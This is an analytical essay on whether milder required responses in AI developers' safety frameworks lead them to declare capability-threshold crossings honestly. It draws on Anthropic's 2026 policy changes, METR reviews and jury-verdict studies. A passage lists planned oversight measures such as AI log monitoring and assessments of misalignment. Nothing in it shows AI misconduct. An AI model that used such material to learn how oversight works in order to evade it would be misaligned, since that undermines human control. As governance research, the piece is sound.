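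The 737 MAX gives only weak support to the idea that one halt prompts others. Foreign regulators grounded the plane first, but the FAA attributed its own decision to new evidence. Bahrami recalled that Boeing showed him flight data from both crashes and described a part from the wreckage, and that he then told the agency's acting head they needed to ground the fleet. According to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, FAA officials were frustrated that other countries had acted before they had data linking the accidents. An AI developer might also be unmoved by a rival's halt, particularly if it stood to gain the rival's customers.

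In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary from April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried about the reverse effect. He argued that by accepting that stopping alone was not viable, Anthropic would make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also feared the loss of the "forcing function of having to stop".

His commentary contains another version of the off-ramp argument, in which the framework itself is the middle option. He wrote that many people who feared AI had treated these policies as a compromise. They could accept the company continuing for now because it would have to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that the promise had given senior Anthropic employees "social license" to work there and had eased the pressure on them from critics. If they are right, a policy whose only response is a halt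 can also draw a company away from stopping, because people press it less to halt now once it has promised to halt later.

### Halts that nobody would have chosen

Karnofsky thinks companies were not going to halt anyway, in which case intermediate options could not have drawn them away from halting. His view has support outside Anthropic. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which was one reason the loss of the promise troubled them less than it troubled others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers who strongly favors a halt, wrote that he had never had the "tiniest credence" in the policy.

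Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had insisted that the old rule's conditions for a pause were very clear, and he saw a substantial chance that they would force one at some point. Habryka opened a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 its price was about zero. That price is poor evidence about the old rule, because Anthropic had already withdrawn it.

If developers would rarely have halted anyway, a menu of intermediate options can prevent few halts. For a company that would have halted after only 2 of every 100 declared threshold crossings, the menu can prevent at most those two. Zvi Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to find reasons to carry on under its new policy too, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it makes a long and costly pause.

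## The argument that cheaper responses make honest declarations more likely

The honest-declaration argument compares the cost of admitting a crossing with the cost of hiding it. A developer that declares has to pay for whatever response its framework requires. A developer that keeps quiet pays nothing unless somebody finds out, and then it may face a fine, a lawsuit, lost customers or the resignation of its safety staff. If it weighs only these costs, it will declare when

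cost of the required response ≤ chance of being found out × penalty

Suppose a company's model has crossed a threshold, and a halt would cost the company 100 while a restricted release would cost it 10. If the company hides the crossing, it has a 0.3 chance of being found out and paying a penalty of 60, so silence costs it 18 on average. It will therefore declare the crossing if the required response is a restricted release, but not if it is a halt.

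Governments can also get a declaration by making silence riskier. They can have outsiders test the models, which raises the chance of discovery, or punish concealment more heavily.

| Chance of being found out | Penalty | Average cost of silence | If a halt follows (100) | If restricted release follows (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 18 | Stays silent | Declares |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | Stays silent | Declares |
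| 0.3 | 150 | 45 | Stays silent | Declares |
| 0.7 | 150 | 105 | Declares | Declares |

In this example, the company accepts a halt only when both the chance of discovery and the penalty rise. With a penalty of 60, even certain discovery would cost it less than halting. But if a regulator who discovers the crossing also orders the halt that the company avoided, the expected cost of silence in the second row becomes 0.7 × (60 + 100) = 112, and the smaller penalty is enough to make the company accept a halt.

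The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out this reasoning in 1994 for offenders who can report themselves. They proposed that people who confess should pay about what they would pay, on average, if they stayed silent. Offending is then no more attractive than before, and the authorities save the cost of catching those who confess. In the first row of the table, that means a response costing about 18. A response costing 10 also gets the company to declare, but the company then loses less by crossing the threshold than it did when it hid the crossing, so it has slightly less reason to avoid crossing.

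Doubt about whether the model has crossed the threshold lowers the expected penalty for silence. If the company thinks the odds are even, and expects a penalty only if the crossing was real, its expected penalty falls from 18 to 9. It will then stay silent even when declaring would only require it to restrict release. Rules that require precautionary declarations are meant to prevent this by prohibiting silence whenever the company cannot rule out a crossing. Somebody still has to show that the company could not rule one out, which may be nearly as hard as showing that the model crossed.

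The calculation also assumes that silence is deliberate. Staff who want to avoid a halt may sincerely persuade themselves that a borderline model has not reached the threshold, and people who believe they are right do not worry much about being caught. A cheaper response removes the reason for this self-persuasion, and outside testers can give a second opinion because they have nothing to lose from the answer.

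### Pressure inside Anthropic

The main evidence that developers feel this pressure comes from Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models had not reached its two highest thresholds. One covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Karnofsky thought that declaring that a model had reached either threshold could do Anthropic extreme damage, because the policy would then require the company to stop or slow down alone, with "little discernible public benefit". He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments.

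Karnofsky saw these decisions up close, and employees seldom volunteer that their employer's judgment is under pressure. But he had been pushing for a looser policy for about a year, partly because of this pressure, and he gives no example of a finding that the pressure changed. His account is good evidence that the prospect of a burdensome response puts pressure on the people who assess models, but not that Anthropic declared fewer threshold crossings because of it.

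The response Karnofsky feared was close to the most burdensome one possible. Staff understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached either threshold, and the company's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach one within two years. Karnofsky saw only two ways to be ready in that time. Anthropic could pause development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

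Anthropic behaved differently at a lower threshold, where it made a precautionary declaration in May 2025. The safeguards for that level were demanding, but the company could build them. The policy and many of the people were the same at both thresholds, but there was a sense of dread at the higher one, where the required response was too burdensome. The contrast fits the argument, although one company at two thresholds is a small sample.

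The pressure was so strong, even though the 2025 policy already allowed interim measures, because those measures had to provide as much assurance as the missing safeguards. Karnofsky saw no feasible way to get that assurance against a state's hackers. Graduated options make declaring easier only if at least one of them is both feasible for the company and sufficient under the policy.

Karnofsky also felt pressure to conclude that the company's safeguards were on track to be strong enough. A menu of responses may ease the first pressure but increase this one. If managers can release a model once its filters are adequate, they no longer need to deny that it is dangerous, but they have a strong incentive to judge the filters adequate. The developer would then declare more crossings while becoming less honest about what it had done in response.

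### The grey zone

Karnofsky expected little public benefit from a declaration because of what he calls a "grey zone". A developer in this zone can no longer make a good case that the risk from its models is low, but it also cannot make a case for high risk that most people would find compelling. Karnofsky believed that the zone could be vast and that Anthropic would spend a long time in it. His example was the May 2025 declaration, where even a large trial had not settled how high the risk was.

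A precautionary rule calls for a company to make a declaration as it enters this zone. If a halt must follow, the company suffers the full harm of halting just when it has the least evidence to show anyone else. Williams and Freund valued a halt as an alarm to others, but Karnofsky thought that a company stopping alone at this point would be seen as raising a false alarm. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, the company would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thought a lone pause could be right in other circumstances, but he objected to a promise that fixed the moment in advance.

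Outside testing is also a weaker alternative to cheaper responses in the grey zone. Testers can expose a company that hides a clear result, but when the results are ambiguous, they will often see what the company saw and be unable to say that it was wrong. Better tests or fuller access would narrow the grey zone. Until then, a company is unlikely to be found out in the cases that Karnofsky expected to be most common.

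### From version 2.2 to version 3.4

Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly since early 2025. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes, and the company's policy page still listed that version as current in early December 2026.

| Version | In force from | Changes that bear on declarations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the threshold for AI research in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. |
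| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the security standard had to stop. |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the promise to hold models back until safeguards were ready with public goals and regular risk reports. |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Made clear that "doubling" means twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. |
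| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports. |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Ruled out a crossing if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI's help. |

The change in version 2.2 made a declaration less burdensome in the same month that Anthropic made one. The company argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the released model's safeguards than through theft by a few skilled employees. That may be right, but the episode shows that a developer can make a response less burdensome by narrowing the standard it has to meet, without adding response options.

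Version 3.0 went much further. It lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold in one column and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do in another. At the threshold for AI research, the industry column asks a developer to argue convincingly that even users and thieves backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe with its models. It also asks for controls that even the developer's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference between the two columns is roughly the burden Anthropic avoided by rewriting the policy.

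Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as strong. In other cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

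Anthropic therefore removed the implied halt instead of adding less burdensome steps below it. This reduced the disincentive to declare by more than a menu of responses normally would. Even if the company became more candid afterwards, a smaller reduction might not be enough. If it did not, defenders of milder menus would have to explain why removing nearly all of the disincentive had failed to make it more candid.

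The policy rewrite also removed the threshold for entry-level research, two weeks after Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The current policy has no threshold at that level, although Anthropic notes that adding an earlier one may be sensible. A separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings covers much of the same danger of sabotage. But nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have declared that a model had crossed the old threshold once doing so imposed little burden.

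### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report alongside version 3.0. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that Anthropic's survey of how much its staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

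Staff probably did much of the work on that report while the old policy was still in force, so it is a weak test of the new one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a better test, because the company had removed the implied halt almost six months earlier and the report covered models as of 15 July.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have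 been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a crossing. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

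Anthropic's public wording was thus defensible, but more reassuring than its private view. The answer would not have triggered a halt, so fear of a halt cannot explain the difference. A developer also has reasons to reassure customers, regulators and the press, and a milder response does not remove those reasons. Staff were franker in the version that went to METR. The less drastic consequences of a declaration may have encouraged that frankness, but there is no private report from before the change to compare it with.

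### The declaration of November 2026

METR had meanwhile gained unusual access to Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked for eleven weeks, until 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

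The main measurement behind this was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. A threshold of a doubling falls near the middle of this evidence, so Anthropic could have defended either answer.

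Anthropic chose to declare that it had met the threshold, and told American regulators so on 10 November in an amendment to the documents for its planned share offering. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the finding rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

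The timing of Anthropic's declaration supports the honest-declaration argument. The company made it on mixed evidence, before it had found that any current model met the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, declaring a dramatic acceleration would have obliged it to stop or slow down, possibly for years. It seems unlikely that the company would have volunteered to do that based on a forecast.

### What the declaration triggered

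Anthropic's planned responses to this threshold do not include a halt. The policy commits the company to ambitious security research and to keeping central logs of all critical AI development. AI systems will search these logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic will also assess its models systematically for misalignment, and test its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses do. It will cover all this work in risk reports that at least one outside party reviews.

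Some of this work was under way or finished before the declaration. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal for testing its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders. The required response therefore added little to what the company was already spending. Under the cost condition, Anthropic would have had reason to declare even if almost nobody could have caught it staying silent.

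The declaration may not even have triggered the policy's compulsory outside review. Anthropic must arrange a full review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the report. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic's November conclusion was about its rate of progress and expected future models, and it did not name any model as having crossed. On a literal reading, the duty would begin only when Anthropic named one. However, the separate plan to have risk reports reviewed at this threshold suggests that the duty has already begun. Risk reports are due every three to six months, so the next one should show which reading is right by February 2027.

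The promises to delay probably haven't been triggered either. A model that Anthropic will soon develop could trigger the first, but the company would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and Karnofsky had written in February that some were. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

### Other reasons for the declaration

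Anthropic changed its threshold twice between rewriting the policy and making the declaration, so it is hard to say what the company would have declared under a fixed rule. If anything, the changes made the threshold harder to cross. Version 3.1 made clear that AI must double progress in capabilities, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal post she wrote as a METR employee who had not worked on its assessment.

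She notes that capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, which raises her estimate to about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

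If Cotra is roughly right, Anthropic would have met a threshold based on productivity well before November. So the redefinition cannot explain why the company declared, though it may help explain why it did not declare sooner. Version 3.4 took effect only a week before the date the August report covered, and it is unclear whether the earlier wording would have produced a declaration in August. Anthropic says it changed the definition because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which it has found hard to define.

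The share offering is a more serious rival explanation. American law makes a company liable to investors if the documents for a share offering mislead them or leave out something important. Anthropic filed the first of these documents, its *Form S-1* (2026), with regulators on 26 October. Zinner traced how one paragraph changed. Anthropic first warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it declared that it had met the threshold.

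The declaration appeared in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If the company had become more candid only because candour now required less of it, it would have had no reason to confine the news to that filing. The declaration was also based on expected progress, which is about as early as one can be made, and lawyers who fear a lawsuit prefer to disclose early. The place and timing suggest that a high penalty for silence was at least part of the reason for the declaration.

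The declaration may also have been good for business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's plan and reports Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals without such AI. Investors who accept that plan could take news that the threshold has been crossed as a sign of success. The cost condition does not account for this possibility. If declaring a crossing helps the business, a developer may declare crossings that have not happened, and a declaration is then no longer evidence of honesty.

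The third rival explanation is METR's findings, which came out on 5 November, five days before the declaration. Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. After an outside group with inside access has published an estimate of about two, a company that insists on "less than two" risks looking evasive. Under the cost condition, a higher chance of being found out is the other factor that makes honesty more likely.

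Milder consequences for declarations and outside testing may not be separate causes, though. Under the old policy, giving METR eleven weeks of access would have meant inviting outsiders to gather the evidence for a halt. A company with less to lose from the test results has less reason to keep testers out. Anthropic had let an outside group review part of its risk assessment before it changed the policy, so a required halt did not rule out outside review, but no review before the change matched METR's access in the autumn of 2026.

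The terms of review also changed during the year. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

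Finally, the facts may have changed. In July, METR's researchers leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed, but AI progress at Anthropic was fast enough for that to be different by November. If so, any reasonably honest developer would have made the declaration, and it is weak evidence about whether a burdensome response would have prevented it.

### Who should decide

Critics can draw the opposite lesson from Karnofsky's account of the pressure. If a company finds it hard to judge its own models when the result could require an expensive response, someone else could judge them and the response could stay. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework still make the final decision on risk reports. The board and the trust must also approve a report when the company's case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that competitors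 create anyway. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Developers' financial interests strengthen the objection. One reader of Karnofsky's account pointed out that leading figures at Anthropic stood to become billionaires through the share offering. Karnofsky accepted that society cannot leave these decisions to the companies, but another reader complained that he said so in only one sentence, two-thirds of the way through a very long text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

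Defenders of the new policy answer that no suitable reviewer exists yet. Karnofsky wanted outside reviewers with no ties to the company that could bias them or appear to. But many Anthropic employees share social circles with the people who run AI safety groups and may become major donors to those groups, and he expected government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on one company. The company would also find it hard to rebut a reviewer's unreasonable conclusion without revealing secrets. He therefore preferred to experiment with reviews first and require them only at a very high threshold.

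These are reasons to choose a judge carefully, but they do not make the company a better one. METR's work in 2026 suggests that outsiders can judge well enough to correct a misleading emphasis, even though they could not say for certain whether the July models had crossed the threshold. An outside judge with the power to order a halt would face the same uncertainty and would have to decide who bears the risk of a mistake, but it would not lose revenue by answering honestly.

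### What a cheap declaration tells the public

The other objection is that people learn less from a declaration when it has no consequences. A company that must halt after declaring will declare only when it is nearly sure its model has crossed a threshold, while a company that faces no consequences may declare out of caution, for legal protection or to impress investors. Invented figures for 100 models, 20 of which have crossed a threshold, illustrate how this makes declarations less informative.

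| What follows a declaration | Crossed and declared | Not crossed but declared | Crossed, no declaration | Not crossed, no declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | 4 | 0 | 16 | 80 |
| Almost nothing | 18 | 24 | 2 | 56 |

Every declaration is true when a halt follows, but only 18 of 42 (43 per cent) are true when almost nothing follows, so the critics are right that declarations become less reliable. But silence becomes more informative. Among undeclared models, 16 of 96 (about one in six) are dangerous under the halt rule, compared with 2 of 58 (about one in thirty) when almost nothing follows. A regulator deciding which models to inspect might well prefer the weaker response, while someone hoping that a declaration will shock governments into acting would prefer the halt rule.

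In defending the new policy, Karnofsky argued that Anthropic could write more honest risk reports once it no longer had to show either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the required standard. Readers could then compare what different companies published. On this view, the analysis published with a declaration matters more than the declaration itself, and a company that publishes a full analysis does not need to halt development to prove that it is sincere.

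That defence works only if readers can see the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The researchers could not share the forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic based its declaration five days later on expectations about future models, but did not say which models, how much acceleration it expected or when. Readers could not check the forecast or judge its seriousness by what Anthropic had given up.

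## What jurors do when lesser verdicts are added

Few developers have had to decide whether to declare a crossing, and nobody can assign them different frameworks at random. Researchers can do something close to this with simulated juries by varying the verdicts on offer, as judges can in real trials. A jury, like a developer, makes a finding of fact that leads to a consequence, and jurors who think the punishment too harsh may acquit someone they believe guilty. An acquittal corresponds to not declaring a crossing, a conviction for a lesser offence to a declaration followed by an intermediate response, and a conviction for the gravest offence to a halt.

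### A murder trial with no middle verdict

During the Detroit riots of July 1967, police and National Guardsmen searched an annex of the Algiers Motel after a report of gunfire. They found no guns, but by the time the police left, three black men had been shot dead at close range. Ronald August, a white policeman who had shot one of them, was tried for first-degree murder. The judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter, and the jury acquitted August in June 1969. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) reports that many lawyers blamed the lack of a middle verdict. Both sides had objected to the judge's decision, presumably because the prosecution feared an acquittal and the defence feared a murder conviction.

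The social psychologist Neil Vidmar gave simulated jurors a similar shooting case with ambiguous evidence and varied the verdicts they could choose. Kaplan and Simon report his main results, which are enough to calculate the share of lesser verdicts.

| Verdict | First-degree murder the only guilty verdict | Lesser guilty verdicts added |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | 54% | 8% |
| Manslaughter or second-degree murder | Not available | 84% |
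| First-degree murder | 46% | 8% |

Adding lesser verdicts cut acquittals by 46 percentage points and first-degree convictions by 38, so both sides in the August trial had reason to worry. On balance, slightly more than half of the lesser verdicts replaced an acquittal, and the rest replaced a first-degree conviction.

Suppose every defendant was guilty, so that the conviction rate can stand in for the declaration rate. The share of convictions that were for first-degree murder then stands in for the conditional halt rate:

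first-degree murder only: 46% × 100% = 46%

lesser verdicts added: 92% × 9% ≈ 8%

Convictions doubled, so first-degree murder's share of them could have halved without making that verdict any rarer, but it fell to about 9 per cent. If these had been decisions about AI models, there would have been 38 fewer halts and 84 intermediate responses for every 100 crossings. To make up for the lost halts, each intermediate response would have had to remove about 45 per cent of the risk. The figure was only 8 per cent in the earlier worked example, where developers halted after just 10 of every 100 crossings and a menu therefore had fewer halts to displace.

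### Strong and weak evidence

Vidmar used one crime and one level of evidence. Kaplan and Simon used a different crime and varied the strength of the evidence. They asked 307 white students at Wayne State University to judge a driver who had killed a pedestrian. In the version with the strongest evidence, the driver was drunk, had a bad record and had run a red light. In the version with the weakest, he was sober and the victim had darted out against the light. Other students read evidence of moderate strength or a mixture of strong and weak points.

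The researchers described each guilty verdict only by its sentence: 1 to 5 years for manslaughter, 5 to 20 years for second-degree murder, and 25 years to life for first-degree murder. Some students could choose any of the three or acquit, while others had only one guilty verdict available. The victim was black in half the versions and white in the rest. The victim's race made little difference, so the table pools the versions. One printed figure for the moderate evidence conflicts with the paper's totals, and the table follows the totals.

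| Evidence | Acquittals, first-degree murder only | Acquittals, all verdicts | First-degree verdicts, first-degree murder only | First-degree verdicts, all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 43% | 7% | 57% | 7% |
| Mixed | 80% | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| Moderate | 88% | 47% | 13% | 0% |
| Weak | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the lost first-degree verdicts came from the cases with strong evidence. This counts against a menu, because a halt matters most when the evidence of danger is strong. With mixed or moderate evidence, which is closer to Karnofsky's grey zone, few students had chosen first-degree murder in the first place. Convictions in these two groups rose from 17 to 59 per cent. By the same calculation as before, intermediate responses would need to remove about 58 per cent of the risk in the strong cases, but only about 28 per cent in the mixed and moderate ones. These figures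 are rough, because each percentage in the table is based on only 15 to 22 students.

A lesser verdict can also be the right one. Kaplan and Simon suggested that students thought a traffic death could never deserve more than a manslaughter conviction. When the evidence was strong and first-degree murder was the only conviction available, they had to free a guilty man or punish him too harshly. Some of the halts that developers would forgo if they had graduated options may likewise be out of proportion to the danger.

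Among the students who had only one guilty verdict available, about 76 per cent acquitted when that verdict was first-degree murder, about 61 per cent when it was second-degree murder, and 49 per cent when it was manslaughter. With all three available, 44 per cent acquitted, which was not significantly different from the rate with manslaughter alone. The mildest verdict thus seems to account for most of the drop in acquittals, and keeping first-degree murder on the list did not put people off convicting. If developers behave similarly, a framework can keep a halt as its most severe option without discouraging declarations, provided that developers may choose something milder.

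*Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) offers one reason why middle verdicts are so popular. In five experiments on legal decisions, people judged the same option more favourably when it was in the middle of the range than when it was at one end. This is the compromise effect that Simonson found with calculators. It cannot be the whole explanation, because manslaughter reduced acquittals just as well when it was the only guilty verdict and therefore not a middle option.

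### A new category can change the finding

In Vidmar's experiment, each extra verdict carried its own punishment. More recent experiments added a milder description of what the defendant had done, but no milder conviction. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, asked 202 online participants to judge a car thief who fled the police, crossed to the wrong side of a highway and killed another driver. All learned that he was guilty of second-degree murder only if he had caused the death knowingly, meaning he was aware that it was practically certain.

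When participants could choose only between "knowingly" and "not knowingly", 73 per cent said he had acted knowingly. Other participants could also choose "recklessly", which the judge defined as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Of these, 17 per cent chose "knowingly" and 80 per cent chose "recklessly". Both groups had the same facts and the same test for murder, but the second group returned far fewer murder convictions.

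Part of this drop came from making people pick a single answer. In a second experiment, with 198 participants, those who heard about recklessness answered a separate yes-or-no question about each state of mind and could say yes to both. Of these, 34 per cent found that he had acted knowingly, against 58 per cent of those who heard only about knowledge. In a later experiment, Mott and Solomon mentioned recklessness in the judge's instructions but did not let participants choose it, and participants were again less likely to say "knowingly". Hearing about recklessness seems to have narrowed what they took "knowingly" to mean.

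Real juries have to agree on a verdict, which could magnify such a shift. If six jurors decided independently at the rates in the second experiment, the chance that all six would find knowledge would fall from 4 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Discussion among jurors could raise or lower these odds.

This is a problem for the honest-declaration argument. Suppose a developer adds a category called "approaching the threshold", with no duties attached. Its assessors might then put a borderline model there when they would previously have said that it had crossed. So although a milder response to a crossing gives assessors a reason to declare it, a milder category for the same test results lets them avoid declaring it. None of these experiments involved AI assessors, who have technical definitions and more time than the mock jurors did. However, legal definitions did not remove the effect among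 the mock jurors.

### Convictions at the Old Bailey

Mock jurors know that their verdicts won't send anyone to prison. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) examines real verdicts, using the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. By the early 1800s, English law had more than 200 capital offences, including some petty thefts. Parliament then abolished the death penalty one offence at a time, including for shoplifting in 1820, housebreaking in 1833, burglary and robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841.

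Because the reforms took effect on different dates, the economists could compare the change in conviction rates for each offence that had just stopped being capital with the change over the same years for offences whose status stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that altered all trials at once, such as the arrival of professional police. The analysis covered about 105,000 cases.

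Bindler and Hjalmarsson found that abolition raised the chance of conviction on any charge by 7.6 percentage points, or about 11 per cent, and the chance of conviction on the original charge by 15.9 points. Roughly half of the additional convictions on the original charge therefore replaced acquittals, and the other half replaced lesser verdicts. Among convicted defendants, the share found guilty of a lesser offence fell by 15.3 points, and recommendations for mercy fell by 6 points.

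Hjalmarsson explained in Probable Causation's *Episode 31* (2020) that jurors' behaviour depended on whether they could convict a defendant of a lesser offence that did not carry the death penalty. The law graded many thefts by value, so a jury could spare a thief's life by finding that he had stolen less than five shillings. After abolition, juries convicted property defendants about as often as before, but more often of the full charge. Most violent crimes had no lesser offence, so before abolition juries had acquitted instead. Abolition raised the conviction rate for violent and sexual offences by 37 per cent.

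Juries undervalued stolen goods to avoid a harsher verdict, and developers may likewise be able to avoid a halt quietly by improvising a response that their policy does not list. If so, adding official intermediate options may not lead them to declare many more threshold crossings. The gain should be greatest where a developer's only alternative to halting is to deny that it crossed the threshold.

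The result for convictions on any charge is less secure than the result for the original charge, because it narrowly fails one of the stricter statistical tests, which the other passes comfortably. The economists also checked whether juries were simply seeing stronger cases after the reforms. The number of trials did not jump, and a search of the transcripts for words such as "evidence" and "witness" gave no sign that the evidence had improved.

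The American Revolution forced a second change in punishment. Before 1776, about three quarters of sentences at the Old Bailey were to transportation, which meant being shipped to America. The Revolution ended this, and courts sent many people to prisons or to hulks on the Thames instead. The American Economic Association's summary *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) puts the resulting rise in the chance of conviction at about 5 percentage points. The chance rose only for non-capital offences, where the expected punishment had clearly become milder. Nearly every offence had been eligible for transportation, so the researchers had no good comparison group and could not rule out other effects of the war. Convictions fell when transportation resumed, this time to Australia, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

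Both reforms removed a harsh punishment without changing which verdicts jurors could choose, so they are more like Anthropic's decision to drop its required halt than like adding steps short of a halt. Even abolishing the death penalty raised overall convictions by only about a tenth, far less than the doubling among Vidmar's mock jurors.

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, put this behaviour into an economic model. Courts convict only beyond reasonable doubt, so a heavier penalty makes conviction less likely. In this model, imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime, and he concluded that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

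### Milder punishments that replaced leniency

In the jury experiments, jurors almost never chose the gravest verdict once lesser ones were added. Sentencing reforms have often had the opposite effect. Judges often used the American programmes that Tonry reviewed in place of ordinary probation, and in New South Wales the number of people in prison rose along with the number of suspended sentences.

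One reason is which verdicts the lesser ones replaced. In the weak-evidence version of the traffic case, they could replace only acquittals, because none of the students chose first-degree murder even when it was the only way to convict. This resembles net widening on a small scale. Kaplan and Simon warned that juries with more options might convict innocent people of minor offences. Similarly, a developer with a response available that causes little disruption might declare threshold crossings that have not happened, which would waste some effort but would not reduce the number of halts.

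The other reason is that a verdict is final, while a suspended sentence can still lead to prison. An intermediate response to a dangerous model will be more like a suspended sentence if the developer has said which findings would lead to a halt, and more like a manslaughter verdict if the developer then treats the matter as settled.

### How developers differ from jurors

Jurors neither gain nor lose money by their verdict. At the Old Bailey the judge set the sentence, yet jurors still acquitted strangers to save them from it. They seem to have been more reluctant to expose women to it: for violent crimes, abolition raised the conviction rate by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men. A company assessing its own model is deciding whether to punish itself, so it probably has a stronger motive than any juror to deny a crossing when a halt would follow, and to take the mildest response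 once it has admitted one. The experiments don't show which of these two motives self-interest would strengthen more.

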